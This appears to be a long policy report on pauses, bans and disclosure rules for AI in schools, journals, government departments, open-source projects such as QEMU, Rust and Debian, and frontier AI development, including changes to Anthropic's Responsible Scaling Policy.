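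According to the same article, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Letting schools resume "when AI improves learning" would therefore be a poor rule, because whether it does depends on the product and how students use it. New York's moratorium covers both an AI tutor that asks a child to explain each step and a chatbot that writes the child's essay.

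A workable condition would be much narrower. For example, the city could allow a reading tutor in third grade if two independently funded trials found that children who used it for a term did better on a paper test than classmates who did not. Officials would also have to decide in advance what would happen if nobody ran the trials.

The city's pilots are unlikely to provide this evidence. They take place only in high schools, while the full moratorium applies to younger children. Schools volunteer for them, so their students may differ from those elsewhere. The city could reduce that problem by selecting applicant schools by lottery and comparing those selected with those that were not, but it has said only that it is developing a "limited evaluation plan". The AI Moratorium Coalition, a New York group of parents, teachers and students, complains that the policy lacks measures for judging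 the tools.

Other school districts are a more promising source of evidence, because most still allow AI. South Australia learned this way from neighbouring Victoria, where farmers had grown GM canola for a decade. New York would need to find districts willing to run careful trials, because if it only compared two cities, it could easily confuse the effects of AI with other differences between their schools.

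Better test scores would settle only part of the argument, because supporters of the moratorium also object to the collection of children's data, companies' influence over schools and the loss of time with teachers. Some of these are objections of principle, which no trial could answer. Advocates of AI in schools argue that a ban deprives students of skills they will need and that a classroom is the best place to learn them (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*). They too have little evidence, because few studies can show what students gain from using AI.

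### Software that comes with AI built in

A school can't easily switch off generative AI when companies build it into software that students already use. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, says in Klein (2026), *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that separating generative AI from that software may be impossible for a whole school. Presentation programs use generative AI to suggest layouts, and Google puts an AI summary above its search results. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the summary, but they will still see it.

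New York City decided to turn off the AI features in more than 38 programs, and to remove any program where that was not possible. Days before classes began, schools still did not know which tools this would affect, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

In November 2026 Google announced that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and Los Angeles said it was reviewing the announcement (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). This put more pressure on the bans, because a district that depends on the search engine might have to weaken its moratorium for reasons unrelated to learning. Google was making it harder for customers to refuse AI, whereas in 2020 technology companies had themselves refused to sell facial recognition to the police.

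Kelly Clancy, who leads a group of New York parents, argues that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. New York and Los Angeles together have about 1.3 million students, so a company would have a commercial reason to offer them a version without AI. Google's announcement is an early sign that this incentive may not be enough.

Neither district can do much about AI at home. Los Angeles can track students who log in to their school accounts on their own devices, but at the time of the announcement it had no policy on what students could do on those devices. A student who cannot ask a chatbot for help in class might therefore still have it write the homework that evening.

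### The Science journals replace a ban with disclosure

Journal editors have even less control over the tools their authors use. In January 2023 Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science family of journals, barred authors from using text written by ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Authors already had to certify that their work was original, and he reasoned that a chatbot's text was not. Breaking the rule would count as scientific misconduct, like plagiarism or altering an image. The rule exempted data that researchers had deliberately generated with AI for a study.

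The journals changed the policy that November.

| | January 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | AI-generated text "cannot be used" without the editors' explicit permission | Authors may use AI to help write a paper if they disclose it |
| What authors must disclose | Authors had to ask before using AI text | The use of AI, the tool and its version, and the full prompt |
| Images | Not allowed without explicit permission | Still not allowed without explicit permission |
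| Authorship | An AI program cannot be an author | An AI program still cannot be an author |

The journals began allowing AI for text by default, with conditions, instead of pausing its use and granting exemptions. Authors no longer needed to ask an editor before using a chatbot to smooth out awkward English, but they had to report it and take responsibility for any errors. For images, the journals kept the pause and its exemptions. They also barred reviewers from using AI to write their reports, because giving an unpublished manuscript to a chatbot could breach confidentiality.

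The disclosure rule, like the ban, depends on honesty, since an editor can't reliably tell whether a machine wrote a polished paragraph. But authors have less reason to lie now that disclosing chatbot use is part of following the policy. Under the ban, an author who admitted using a chatbot without permission was admitting misconduct.

*Nature*, the main rival of *Science*, had allowed AI-assisted writing with disclosure since January 2023. Authors who resubmitted a rejected paper to the other journal faced different rules for the same text. The wish for a common standard and the difficulty of enforcing a ban probably both contributed to the change at *Science*. Neither reason depended on evidence that chatbots had become accurate. Volunteer software projects and Wikipedia later faced a similar choice between bans and disclosure.

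### Ministries that ask for a case first

Government departments have more control than journals because they buy their own software and employ the people who use it. In Ireland, the National Cyber Security Centre issued advice on generative AI for public bodies in 2023, and the government built on it in guidelines updated in May 2025. According to Sanchez-Graells in *GenAI in the public sector*, the guidelines recommend that access be "restricted by default", with exceptions only for approved business cases.

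The guidelines also require a department to take three steps before any of its staff use the tools: assess the risks, adopt a policy on how staff may use them, and make staff aware of how to use them safely. For example, an official who wants a chatbot to summarise replies to a public consultation must wait until the department has completed those steps and someone has approved the case for that use, so the restriction stays in place if nobody acts.

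Ireland kept its restriction as the starting point and gave departments a way to obtain exemptions, so it has not changed course as the schools and the Science journals did. This is a default pause like the one in the imaginary laboratories, although it is a recommendation.

In December 2023 the Dutch central government took a provisional position that was narrower than Ireland's. It concerned tools the government had no contract for, such as the public version of ChatGPT. Officials thought these tools generally did not "demonstrably" comply with privacy and copyright law, so in principle the government did not permit their use where it risked breaking the law. A department could use such a tool only if both the department and the provider could show that they complied.

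That condition put the burden of proof on those who wanted to use the tool. Departments had an obvious way to meet it on privacy, because a contract could specify where a company stored information and whether it could train its models on that information. A contract would not by itself settle whether the company had trained the model on copyrighted work, so the privacy problem was easier to solve than the copyright one.

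In April 2025 the Dutch government replaced the provisional position with one for the whole public sector. The new position allows generative AI under conditions, including a risk assessment before use. The default became more permissive, but a department still had to do much of the same work before it could start using the technology.

Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who studies public procurement, welcomes both the Irish default and the provisional Dutch one, partly because they force departments to think before they adopt a tool. He concedes that monitoring will be difficult. Staff can open a free chatbot without telling anyone, and suppliers can add AI to programs departments already use, as they do in schools. A long approval process may make unreported chatbot use more common if officials find it easier to get help with routine work on their phones.

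### Why organisations relaxed their rules

New evidence about harm played little part in loosening these bans. David Banks lifted New York's block before anyone could have studied its effects, and the Science journals allowed the tools while they still made errors, holding authors responsible for those errors. The school bans also returned without a decisive study. New York's officials changed their policy between March and September 2026 mainly because parents protested, though the lack of independent research was a good reason for caution.

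Difficulty of enforcement is a better reason for relaxing some bans than others. It supported the journals' change because the ban had encouraged authors to hide their use of AI, and disclosure gave readers that information. It is a weaker reason to let young children use AI in class, because the pause is meant to protect lessons, and a school can stop a seven-year-old from using a reading chatbot during lessons even if it can't control what happens at home.

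Demand from staff seems to have shaped the exceptions. Both school districts still let teachers use AI, a contrast highlighted in the title of a post on a Stanford website, *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*. Treating teachers differently makes sense because an adult who already knows how to write an essay loses less by having a machine draft a worksheet. New York still forbids staff to use AI for grading or for deciding whether a student moves up a year.

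Contracts offer the clearest grounds for relaxing a ban when they can solve the problem that prompted it. Education Week reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had agreed to give school districts stronger contract protections for privacy and safety after a teachers' union demanded safeguards. Such terms could satisfy a ministry worried mainly about confidential data, but they aren't evidence that children learn more with the product. New York's approval process also checks software only for privacy and security for now, though the city has promised to build the capacity to judge whether a program teaches well.

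## AI-written code and text in volunteer projects: QEMU, Rust, Debian and Wikipedia

Volunteer projects can only decide which contributions to accept, whereas a school or ministry can block software on its own computers. QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, banned all AI-written code in June 2025 and has since debated loosening the ban. In August 2026 five teams working on the programming language Rust agreed to accept a little AI-written code under strict conditions. Later that month the developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, voted down a ban. Wikipedia leaves the choice to each language edition.

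### Who decides, and what worries them

Anyone can propose a change to these software projects. A reviewer reads the code and asks for corrections, and a maintainer, who looks after one part of the program, decides whether to merge it.

The projects settle wider questions in different ways. QEMU's developers debate on a public mailing list until they broadly agree. Rust divides authority among teams that decide by consensus, and a leadership council handles matters that affect the whole project. Debian's developers, who numbered 1,045 in August 2026, can put a question to a general vote.

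AI-written contributions trouble these projects for three main reasons, the first of which is copyright. QEMU's contributors must sign each change to certify that they have the legal right to submit it. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and AI coding tools, are trained on code under many licences and may reproduce some of it without the user noticing. A contributor who submits LLM-written code may therefore be unable to know whether they have that right.

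The second is reviewers' time, since a model can write code in minutes but a person still has to read it. The number of bug reports QEMU receives began to climb steeply around March 2026, according to *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026). One person filed 120 plausible reports within a few minutes. Another report used nearly 4,000 words to describe a fault that may not matter. Rust had 1,281 proposed changes waiting in its main code repository when *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) announced the new rules.

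Developers also fear losing their shared understanding of the code. According to Nelson, a polished, well-tested change used to show that its author had made an effort to understand the program and might stay to help maintain it. Reviewers therefore treated it as the start of a working relationship. Now the author may not understand the change, and if an AI agent sent it, there may be no human author.

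Better AI may make fewer mistakes, but it leaves the copyright question open and can add to reviewers' work by making poor contributions harder to recognise. Bennée reports that this has already happened with QEMU's bug reports.

### QEMU starts strict

In *docs*, the patch that set QEMU's policy in June 2025, Berrangé argued that nobody could credibly certify AI-written code while its legal status was unsettled. The project would therefore decline any contribution if reviewers knew or suspected it contained such code. Developers could still use AI for research or debugging, as long as they kept its output out of their submissions.

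Berrangé meant the refusal to be temporary. "It's best to start strict and safe, then relax," according to the patch. Meanwhile, contributors could ask for exceptions case by case, but had to show that the copyright status of the tool's output was clear. This was close to impossible, because the policy was based on the premise that nobody knew that status.

Some developers wanted an exception straight away. Michael Tsirkin asked the project to allow AI tools for routine rewriting, such as updating every line that calls a function after a developer changes how the function works. Kevin Wolf replied that conventional tools already did this reliably. Stefan Hajnoczi pointed out that describing the change to an AI in plain English was easier than programming those tools.

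In September 2025 QEMU clarified its exception process. Bonzini, in *docs/code-provenance*, invited contributors to explain what they wanted to use AI for and to persuade the project that they could credibly certify the result. QEMU would list each exception in its policy. An exception would mean only that the project was comfortable with the argument for one kind of use, not that the general copyright question was settled.

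That same month Bonzini (2025), in *docs/code-provenance*, proposed the first exception, for mechanical changes that would look much the same if a person or any other tool had made them. Peter Maydell preferred a plain "no" until the law was clearer, because each exception would require someone to judge what was risky. Bonzini answered that the ban already depended on contributors' honesty, since reviewers could not tell how someone had made a mechanical change. He expected more people to admit to using AI if the project allowed some uses. He was willing to drop the idea if others disagreed, and eleven months later the policy still listed no exceptions.

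### The proposal to relax QEMU's rule

A cover letter for QEMU's *docs* suggested that the project might reconsider its refusal of AI-written work in a few years. Someone proposed reconsidering it after eleven months. In May 2026, *docs/devel* (Bonzini 2026) set out the kinds of AI-written work that QEMU would accept.

| Contribution | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Mechanical changes | Allowed, though the project prefers conventional tools |
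| Bug fixes | Allowed up to 20 lines, not counting tests |
| Documentation and comments | Allowed if the author checks every technical detail |
| Tests | Allowed if the author confirms that each one tests the right thing |
| Anything else, including core code | The author must approach the maintainer first, who may refuse |

Bonzini argued that the copyright problem looked less likely to cause harm, not that it had gone away. Projects that accepted AI-written code had not run into serious legal trouble, and the software company Red Hat, where several QEMU developers work, considered the risk acceptable. But QEMU lacked a company's legal backing, and even a baseless dispute would distract its developers for a long time. The proposal therefore allowed AI mainly in work that the project could easily remove if someone later found copied code. The limits would also keep reviewers' workload down.

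A few years without serious legal trouble is weak evidence, because copyright owners may not yet have noticed their code in other projects. It is still more evidence than QEMU had in 2025, and the proposal relied on it only for contributions that would be easy to undo.

Maydell was least happy about AI-written documentation, because only a human reader can catch a faulty explanation, whereas a test may catch faulty code. Documentation should also record what the developers intended, but an AI that writes it from the code can only describe what the code does, including its mistakes. Bonzini agreed with both points. Tsirkin valued AI's help for people who don't write English well, and Maydell did not object to using it to correct or translate text a person had written.

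There is no sign that QEMU merged the proposal that summer. On 25 August 2026 QEMU's *Code provenance* still barred all AI-written contributions. In practice, the project may have become more permissive than its written rule. In September Bennée encouraged people who find bugs automatically to propose fixes too, and warned that if a fix meant redesigning much of the program, the LLM might have misunderstood it. That advice seems to assume an AI would help write the fix.

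QEMU had promised to start with a strict rule and relax it later, but after fourteen months it had only clarified how to ask for an exception. It had set no date for relaxing the rule and no test for when the law would be clear enough. Because the existing rule was to refuse AI-written contributions, that rule stayed in force for as long as the developers disagreed.

### Rust lets five teams go first

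Rust's developers disagreed even more widely. Many find AI useful, while others think its effects on society and the climate are bad enough that nobody should use it. In pull request 1040, which introduced the new policy, the Rust Project called it "nigh-impossible" to get everyone to agree on one rule. It also saw good reasons for teams to have different rules. For example, a mistake in the compiler, which turns Rust code into working programs, matters more than one in Clippy, a tool that suggests improvements to code.

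The five teams responsible for the compiler, standard library, type system, documentation tool and build process therefore adopted a policy for the main repository only. Nelson writes that the rule in practice until then had been "anything goes, as long as it's not obviously horrible".

The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* lets contributors use AI however they like in private. They may also use it to find bugs, if they check each bug themselves and disclose the tool. They may not submit documentation, error messages or comments that an AI wrote, apart from trivial changes such as corrected spelling.

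AI-written code falls in between. The policy permits it as an experiment, on five conditions:

- A reviewer has agreed in advance to look at it.
- It is very unlikely to weaken Rust's guarantee that ordinary code can't corrupt a computer's memory.
- It meets at least the same standard as other code.
- It has thorough tests, however hard they are to write.
- The author and the reviewer both commit to understanding it fully.

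Suppose a newcomer wants an AI to improve the internal tool that checks Rust's web links. The tool is not critical, so the change could qualify. But the newcomer can't submit it until a reviewer agrees to review it, and no reviewer has to agree. Such changes are therefore paused by default, though individual reviewers can allow exceptions within limits the teams have set.

Established members of the project are exempt from the second condition, though the policy strongly discourages them from using the exemption. AI is good at writing code that looks right, and faults in the memory guarantee are hard to find by testing.

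The policy also contains a pause that would start and end automatically, whereas most of the other pauses ended only when people agreed to end them. If AI wrote more than half of the changes merged in any six weeks, the teams would merge no new AI-written changes for at least ten days, and until the share fell below half. The share would fall during the pause because only human-written changes would be added to the count while older AI-written ones dropped out. The pause depends on an accurate count, however, and a change whose author hid the use of AI would be counted as human work.

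A contributor to *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a Rust forum discussion, objected that the rules presume AI-assisted work to be inferior. The rules do hold it to a higher standard, partly because reviewers can no longer take even excellent code as a sign that its author understands it. The objection is stronger against the documentation rule, which forbids text that began as AI output, however carefully a person has edited it.

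### Who can change Rust's policy

| Change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake or similar | Whoever normally approves changes |
| Adding or cancelling a rule | Each of the five teams, with two approvals and no objections |
| Ending the policy | The five teams together |
| Ending it because it is doing harm | The leadership council, after someone presents evidence |
| Overriding it | A project-wide body on AI, if Rust creates one |

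Any one of the five teams can block a major change, so the policy could outlast the support for it, as the whaling moratorium did. But Rust's leadership council can rewrite the procedure if it proves unworkable or stops a team from running its own affairs, a safeguard the whaling commission lacked.

Nelson says the policy is easier to change than it was to adopt, and complains of "nightmare" approvals that needed 30 people. But the experiment has no end date. The teams want to know whether people are doing useful things with AI, learning, and coming back to contribute. They have not said what answers would lead them to loosen the rules, or when they will decide.

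Teams that did not ratify the policy, such as the language design team, can still write their own, and Rust's other repositories can have their own policies too. The five teams have in effect opted in to a restriction that does not apply to the rest of the project by default.

### A ban for the whole Rust project

In May, the contributor clarfonthey (2026) had proposed a stricter rule for the whole organisation in *Project-wide LLM policy* (RFC 3959). The proposal at first stressed honesty about AI use. Ten days later, clarfonthey revised it to forbid any use of AI that shaped a contribution more than trivially. People who admitted such use would have their contribution rejected but face no other penalty.

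RFC 3959 would have made refusal the default everywhere, but teams could still adopt their own policies before or after it, and these would stand until the project made the rules consistent. Rust's main repository already rejected contributions generated with almost no effort and banned repeat offenders, and the proposal would have extended that practice to every repository. According to the Rust Project (2026), members who use AI heavily and members who condemn it had all supported that measure.

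The case for going further was mostly ethical. The proposal's objections are that AI companies took training data without permission, underpay the workers who filter it and run data centres that pollute. The revision was prompted by news that a data centre in Memphis would supply computing power for the coding tool Claude Code. clarfonthey blames that data centre for polluting a historically Black community. In Herzog and Parson's terms, this is a principled-conflict moratorium, and improvements in the quality of AI-written code would not end it.

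Copyright played a smaller part. The Rust Foundation's lawyers had no significant concerns about accepting AI-written code. They expected more courts to find that nobody owns it, which would leave Rust free to distribute it. QEMU has more reason to worry because its "copyleft" licence, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their code, can bind them only if someone holds the copyright. Rust's licences require much less, so the two projects can reasonably reach different legal conclusions about the same tools.

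Several people commenting on the proposal wrote that they would contribute to Rust only if it adopted a ban. Some AI users had said they would ignore one. Neither group is a fair sample of Rust's contributors, so these comments don't show under which policy the project would lose more people.

On 11 June 2026 the leadership council took RFC 3959 off its list because there was nothing concrete to discuss. Supporters could bring it back once the policy for the main repository was settled. That policy was settled in August, but in the announcement Nelson still described a project-wide policy as something Rust would benefit from having.

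### Debian votes down a ban

Debian's developers decided by vote and did not need a consensus. Their *General Resolution* (2026) put eight proposals to a vote between 15 and 28 August, after three weeks of discussion. Voters ranked the proposals and could place "None of the above" anywhere in their ranking. A proposal was eliminated if most voters ranked it below "None of the above".

| Proposal | Preferred it to "None of the above" | Preferred "None of the above" |
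|---|---|---|
| Ban all AI-assisted contributions in the Social Contract | 144 | 257 |
| Allow them on conditions, including disclosure | 267 | 139 |
| Reject AI as far as practical | 176 | 230 |
| Allow AI in Debian's own work, with a label | 259 | 146 |
| "Responsible Use of Generative AI" | 281 | 126 |
| Discourage AI but leave the choice to contributors | 276 | 133 |
| Refuse AI output but allow AI as a research aid | 213 | 192 |
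| Discourage AI because of the climate | 225 | 176 |

The ban's supporters wanted to write it into the Social Contract, Debian's statement of its basic commitments, a change that required three votes in favour for every one against. With 401 developers expressing a preference, the ban needed 301 votes. It got 144, so it would also have failed under a simple majority.

A narrow majority of voters, 213 to 192, still preferred one restriction, the seventh proposal, to no decision at all. It would have banned AI-written text and code but let developers use AI to explore and analyse, much like the Rust policy that helped to inspire it. The outright ban probably lost some votes because it covered any work done with AI's assistance and tied the rule to a document that is hard to amend. But even the milder restriction lost to the winning proposal, by 251 to 139.

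"Responsible Use of Generative AI" beat each of the other seven options in a direct comparison. It neither endorses nor forbids AI. Contributors must understand and test what they submit, and they are as responsible for it as for any other contribution. They should consult the project before making large-scale automated changes, and they must not share confidential material, such as details of unpublished security flaws, with outside AI services without permission. The statement encourages disclosure but doesn't require it. The option that came closest, which asked contributors to disclose substantial use of AI, lost by 203 to 148.

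Debian's position is also easy to revise. The statement describes the project's view when it was adopted, and that view may change without another vote. The ban would have been much harder to undo, because amending the Social Contract again would have required another three-to-one majority.

Supporters of the ban admitted that it would be hard to enforce and described it as a statement of intent. It also would not have covered AI-written code in software from outside the project, which makes up most of what Debian packages.

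### Wikipedia and other projects

Each language edition of Wikipedia sets its own rules on AI. German editors voted 208 to 108 for a ban. The English edition also bans AI-written articles, with two exceptions. Editors may ask an AI to suggest small corrections to their own writing, and they may use it to translate articles from other editions, as long as they check the result.

This arrangement lets each edition keep its own rules, but the translation exception means that if another edition accepts an AI-written article, an English Wikipedia editor can translate it, along with any errors. English Wikipedia therefore depends partly on how carefully volunteers at other editions check their articles.

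Gentoo, another version of Linux, also has a ban, and Debian lists the Gentoo council's AI policy among the sources for its own unsuccessful policy. One suggestion in the community around Drupal, a system for building websites, was a moratorium that the project would revisit periodically. This would at least give members a regular occasion to argue about ending the moratorium, which QEMU's promise to relax its ban did not.

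Some projects are still relaxing their rules on AI-written code, while others face proposals to tighten them. In November 2026 Libreboot, which replaces the software that starts up a computer, dropped its total ban. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that the project now aims to reduce AI-written code and allows exceptions when necessary. In September nyalldawson, a contributor to the mapping program QGIS, had proposed in *Add QEP428* that the project change its policy to a strict "NOT ALLOWED".

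### When one maintainer's consent is enough

QEMU's May 2026 proposal and Rust's policy both keep a general restriction but let one willing person accept an AI-written change. In effect, a maintainer in charge of part of a program can opt out of the restriction one contribution at a time. Colleagues who dislike AI don't have to review the change.

Maydell noticed that letting maintainers choose suits QEMU's worry about review time better than its worry about copied code. A maintainer who agrees to review a long AI-written change uses their own time, so it makes sense to leave the choice to them. But copied code is a risk to everyone, because other parts of the program may come to depend on it, and the whole project would then have to untangle them. Maydell thought that a limit meant to contain this damage should bind every maintainer.

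Tsirkin replied that a maintainer could recognise code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was almost impossible. Bonzini gave the example of a developer who writes code to work with a new Linux feature, then uses AI to adjust it as the Linux developers revise their side. The design is still the developer's own, so the AI has less chance to bring in someone else's work.

These are good reasons to trust a maintainer's judgement in some cases, but a maintainer who badly wants a feature may underestimate the risk of accepting it. Bonzini's September 2025 proposal had a safeguard against this, under which maintainers were to get a second opinion and not apply the exception to their own work. The 2026 proposal left that safeguard out, but it was worth keeping because a second maintainer has less to gain from the change and would share the consequences if it went wrong.

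Consent suits Rust better because its lawyers were less worried about copyright. But AI-written code can still affect people who did not agree to it, because everyone who later works on that part of the program has to read it. Rust therefore sets requirements for quality and testing that a willing reviewer can't waive.

### Enforcing a rule that nobody can check

Reviewers can't reliably tell who or what wrote a piece of code, and Rust's policy states that many of its clauses are unenforceable. It is meant to make contributors choose between following the rules and knowingly breaking them. A form will ask authors whether an AI wrote their code, so nobody can later claim they didn't know it mattered. Contributors who lie get a warning and may be banned after repeated violations. Reviewers usually respond to honest mistakes by asking for corrections or closing the proposed change.

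The policy also tells reviewers not to act as detectives or treat writing style as evidence. It notes that neurodivergent people and people who write English as a second language are among the most likely to be falsely accused. Reviewers with doubts should report them privately to the moderators, and nobody may harass a contributor for using AI.

QEMU's proposal also relied on disclosure. Authors would add a line to each change saying whether they had used AI for code, tests, documentation or research. They would not have to name the model, because the line was meant to help reviewers decide what to check.

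Disclosure works best when honest people lose little by it. At the Science journals, an author who admits to using a chatbot can still publish the paper. In Rust, a newcomer who admits it has to find a willing reviewer and meet stricter conditions, and one who hides it avoids both. RFC 3959 would have penalised disclosure more heavily, since anyone who disclosed substantial use of AI would have had their work rejected. Bonzini's argument for exceptions therefore also applies to Rust, because stricter rules give contributors more reason to hide their use of AI.

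Debian doesn't require contributors to disclose their use of AI, though they have little reason to hide it. Developers who want to avoid AI-written work therefore can't rely on labels, and the project will find it harder to learn whether such work causes more problems than other work.

Rust is better placed to learn from AI-written contributions, because its policy requires a label on every AI-written change and the teams plan to study what happens to those changes and their authors. The results may be too favourable to AI, since contributors who disclose their use of it and find a reviewer in advance are probably more careful than those who do neither.

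## Pausing advanced AI: open letters, company commitments and data-centre moratoria

Rust and Debian had to decide whether to accept work produced by AI. Since 2023 people have also argued about whether companies should pause building more powerful AI. Much of what they call a "pause" never stopped anything. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, but no leading laboratory adopted it. Later that year the AI company Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, but it gave up most of that promise in February 2026. In November 2026 it did delay training its next model, by at least six weeks.

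### Six months for systems beyond GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter has collected more than 31,000 signatures. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, in a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors". It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

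During the six months, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. Other AI research and the use of systems already on the market would continue.

The scope of the pause was hard to determine because the Future of Life Institute gave no way to measure a system's power. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to models "larger than GPT-4", but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, and a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one. The institute also did not name anyone to judge, after six months, whether the new safety rules were good enough.

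The institute listed human cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as evidence that society can stop a dangerous technology. Gain-of-function research is weaker evidence than it seems, because in 2014 the American government could withhold its own money but could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. The leading AI laboratories run mainly on private money, so a government would probably need a law to stop them.

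Almost none of the early signatories who took part in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) had signed with much hope of a six-month halt. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Some signed to give companies an excuse to be careful, and others to make regulators or the public pay attention. The sample is small and may not be typical, but it suggests that not all of the 31,000 signatories supported the letter's terms.

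The letter may have done more for these other aims. That October, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England in November. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) credit expert warnings with triggering this political action. The timing fits their account, though ChatGPT's popularity would have drawn governments' attention even without the letter.

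### Later calls and their conditions for lifting

Later proposals replaced the six months with conditions.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
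| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States | A law on AI that expressly ends the moratorium |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Advanced AI development | A working federal regulator with rules and model reviews |

The 2025 statement also came from the Future of Life Institute and has about 134,000 signatures. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful thinking. In the institute's own polling, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroboration, but the finding they report, that 61 percent thought AI posed risks to humanity, doesn't measure support for a prohibition.

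The statement's two conditions resemble the "broad societal consensus" that the 2015 summit called for before anyone edited a human embryo for pregnancy. Neither the statement nor the summit specified who would certify the consensus. But the statement's second condition, public support, gives people outside the field a say, which the Asilomar organisers did not.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. It has not become law, and at the time of the announcement, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that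 the bill's support was unclear.

The permanent ban could cover more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar summarise it, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say models already on sale meet that description. If a court agreed, the ban would cover much of what the bill is meant only to pause.

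The temporary pause has a different weakness. It would last until the government had built a regulator, so if Congress created one but gave it too little money to operate, the pause would continue by default. American embryo research stopped similarly after 1980, when the ethics board that had to review proposals ceased to exist.

By 2026 people inside the laboratories were also calling for restraint, though mostly for a way to slow down rather than an immediate halt. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that more than 1,100 staff of leading laboratories had signed a letter saying the world lacked the tools to set the pace of AI deliberately. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In June Anthropic said the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily halt AI development, according to The Philadelphia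 Inquirer (2026).

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic was sincere. "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead," he said of Amodei in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic's commitments show its intentions better than its essays do, and it had loosened its most important commitment four months earlier.

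### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, just as the letter's six months would have run out. Anthropic (2023) defined AI safety levels that matched degrees of danger with required precautions, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. A level 3 model, for example, might substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its systems secure enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal it.

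Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outstripped its ability to take these precautions. Like the Rust teams' limit on AI-written changes, this pause had conditions for starting and ending that were written in advance. It would have started when a model became too dangerous for the existing precautions and ended when better ones were in place. Anthropic did not need anyone else's agreement to pause, and the quoted sentence made no exception for what its rivals were doing.

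By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had gained an exception. The main text still had a firm rule for a model in training that became as capable as one needing level 3 security: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". But under a footnote, if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the total risk and press the American government to regulate.

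### What it changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made the exception a central part of the policy. The company now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one.

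- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until it does at least as well.

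If Anthropic builds a highly capable model while a rival with poor security is a month behind, neither promise applies, because the rival is both close and careless. Anthropic may still choose to wait, and in April 2026 it added a sentence clarifying that it can pause whenever it sees fit. But it has no obligation to pause in this situation, where a race would be most dangerous.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. The first was uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

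The second reason was that Anthropic had hoped dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, but found that they were prioritising competitiveness and growth. The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a finding by the think tank RAND that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

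All three rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Critics answered that a promise to pause means little if the company can withdraw it before keeping it requires any sacrifice. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments could be trusted. He asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

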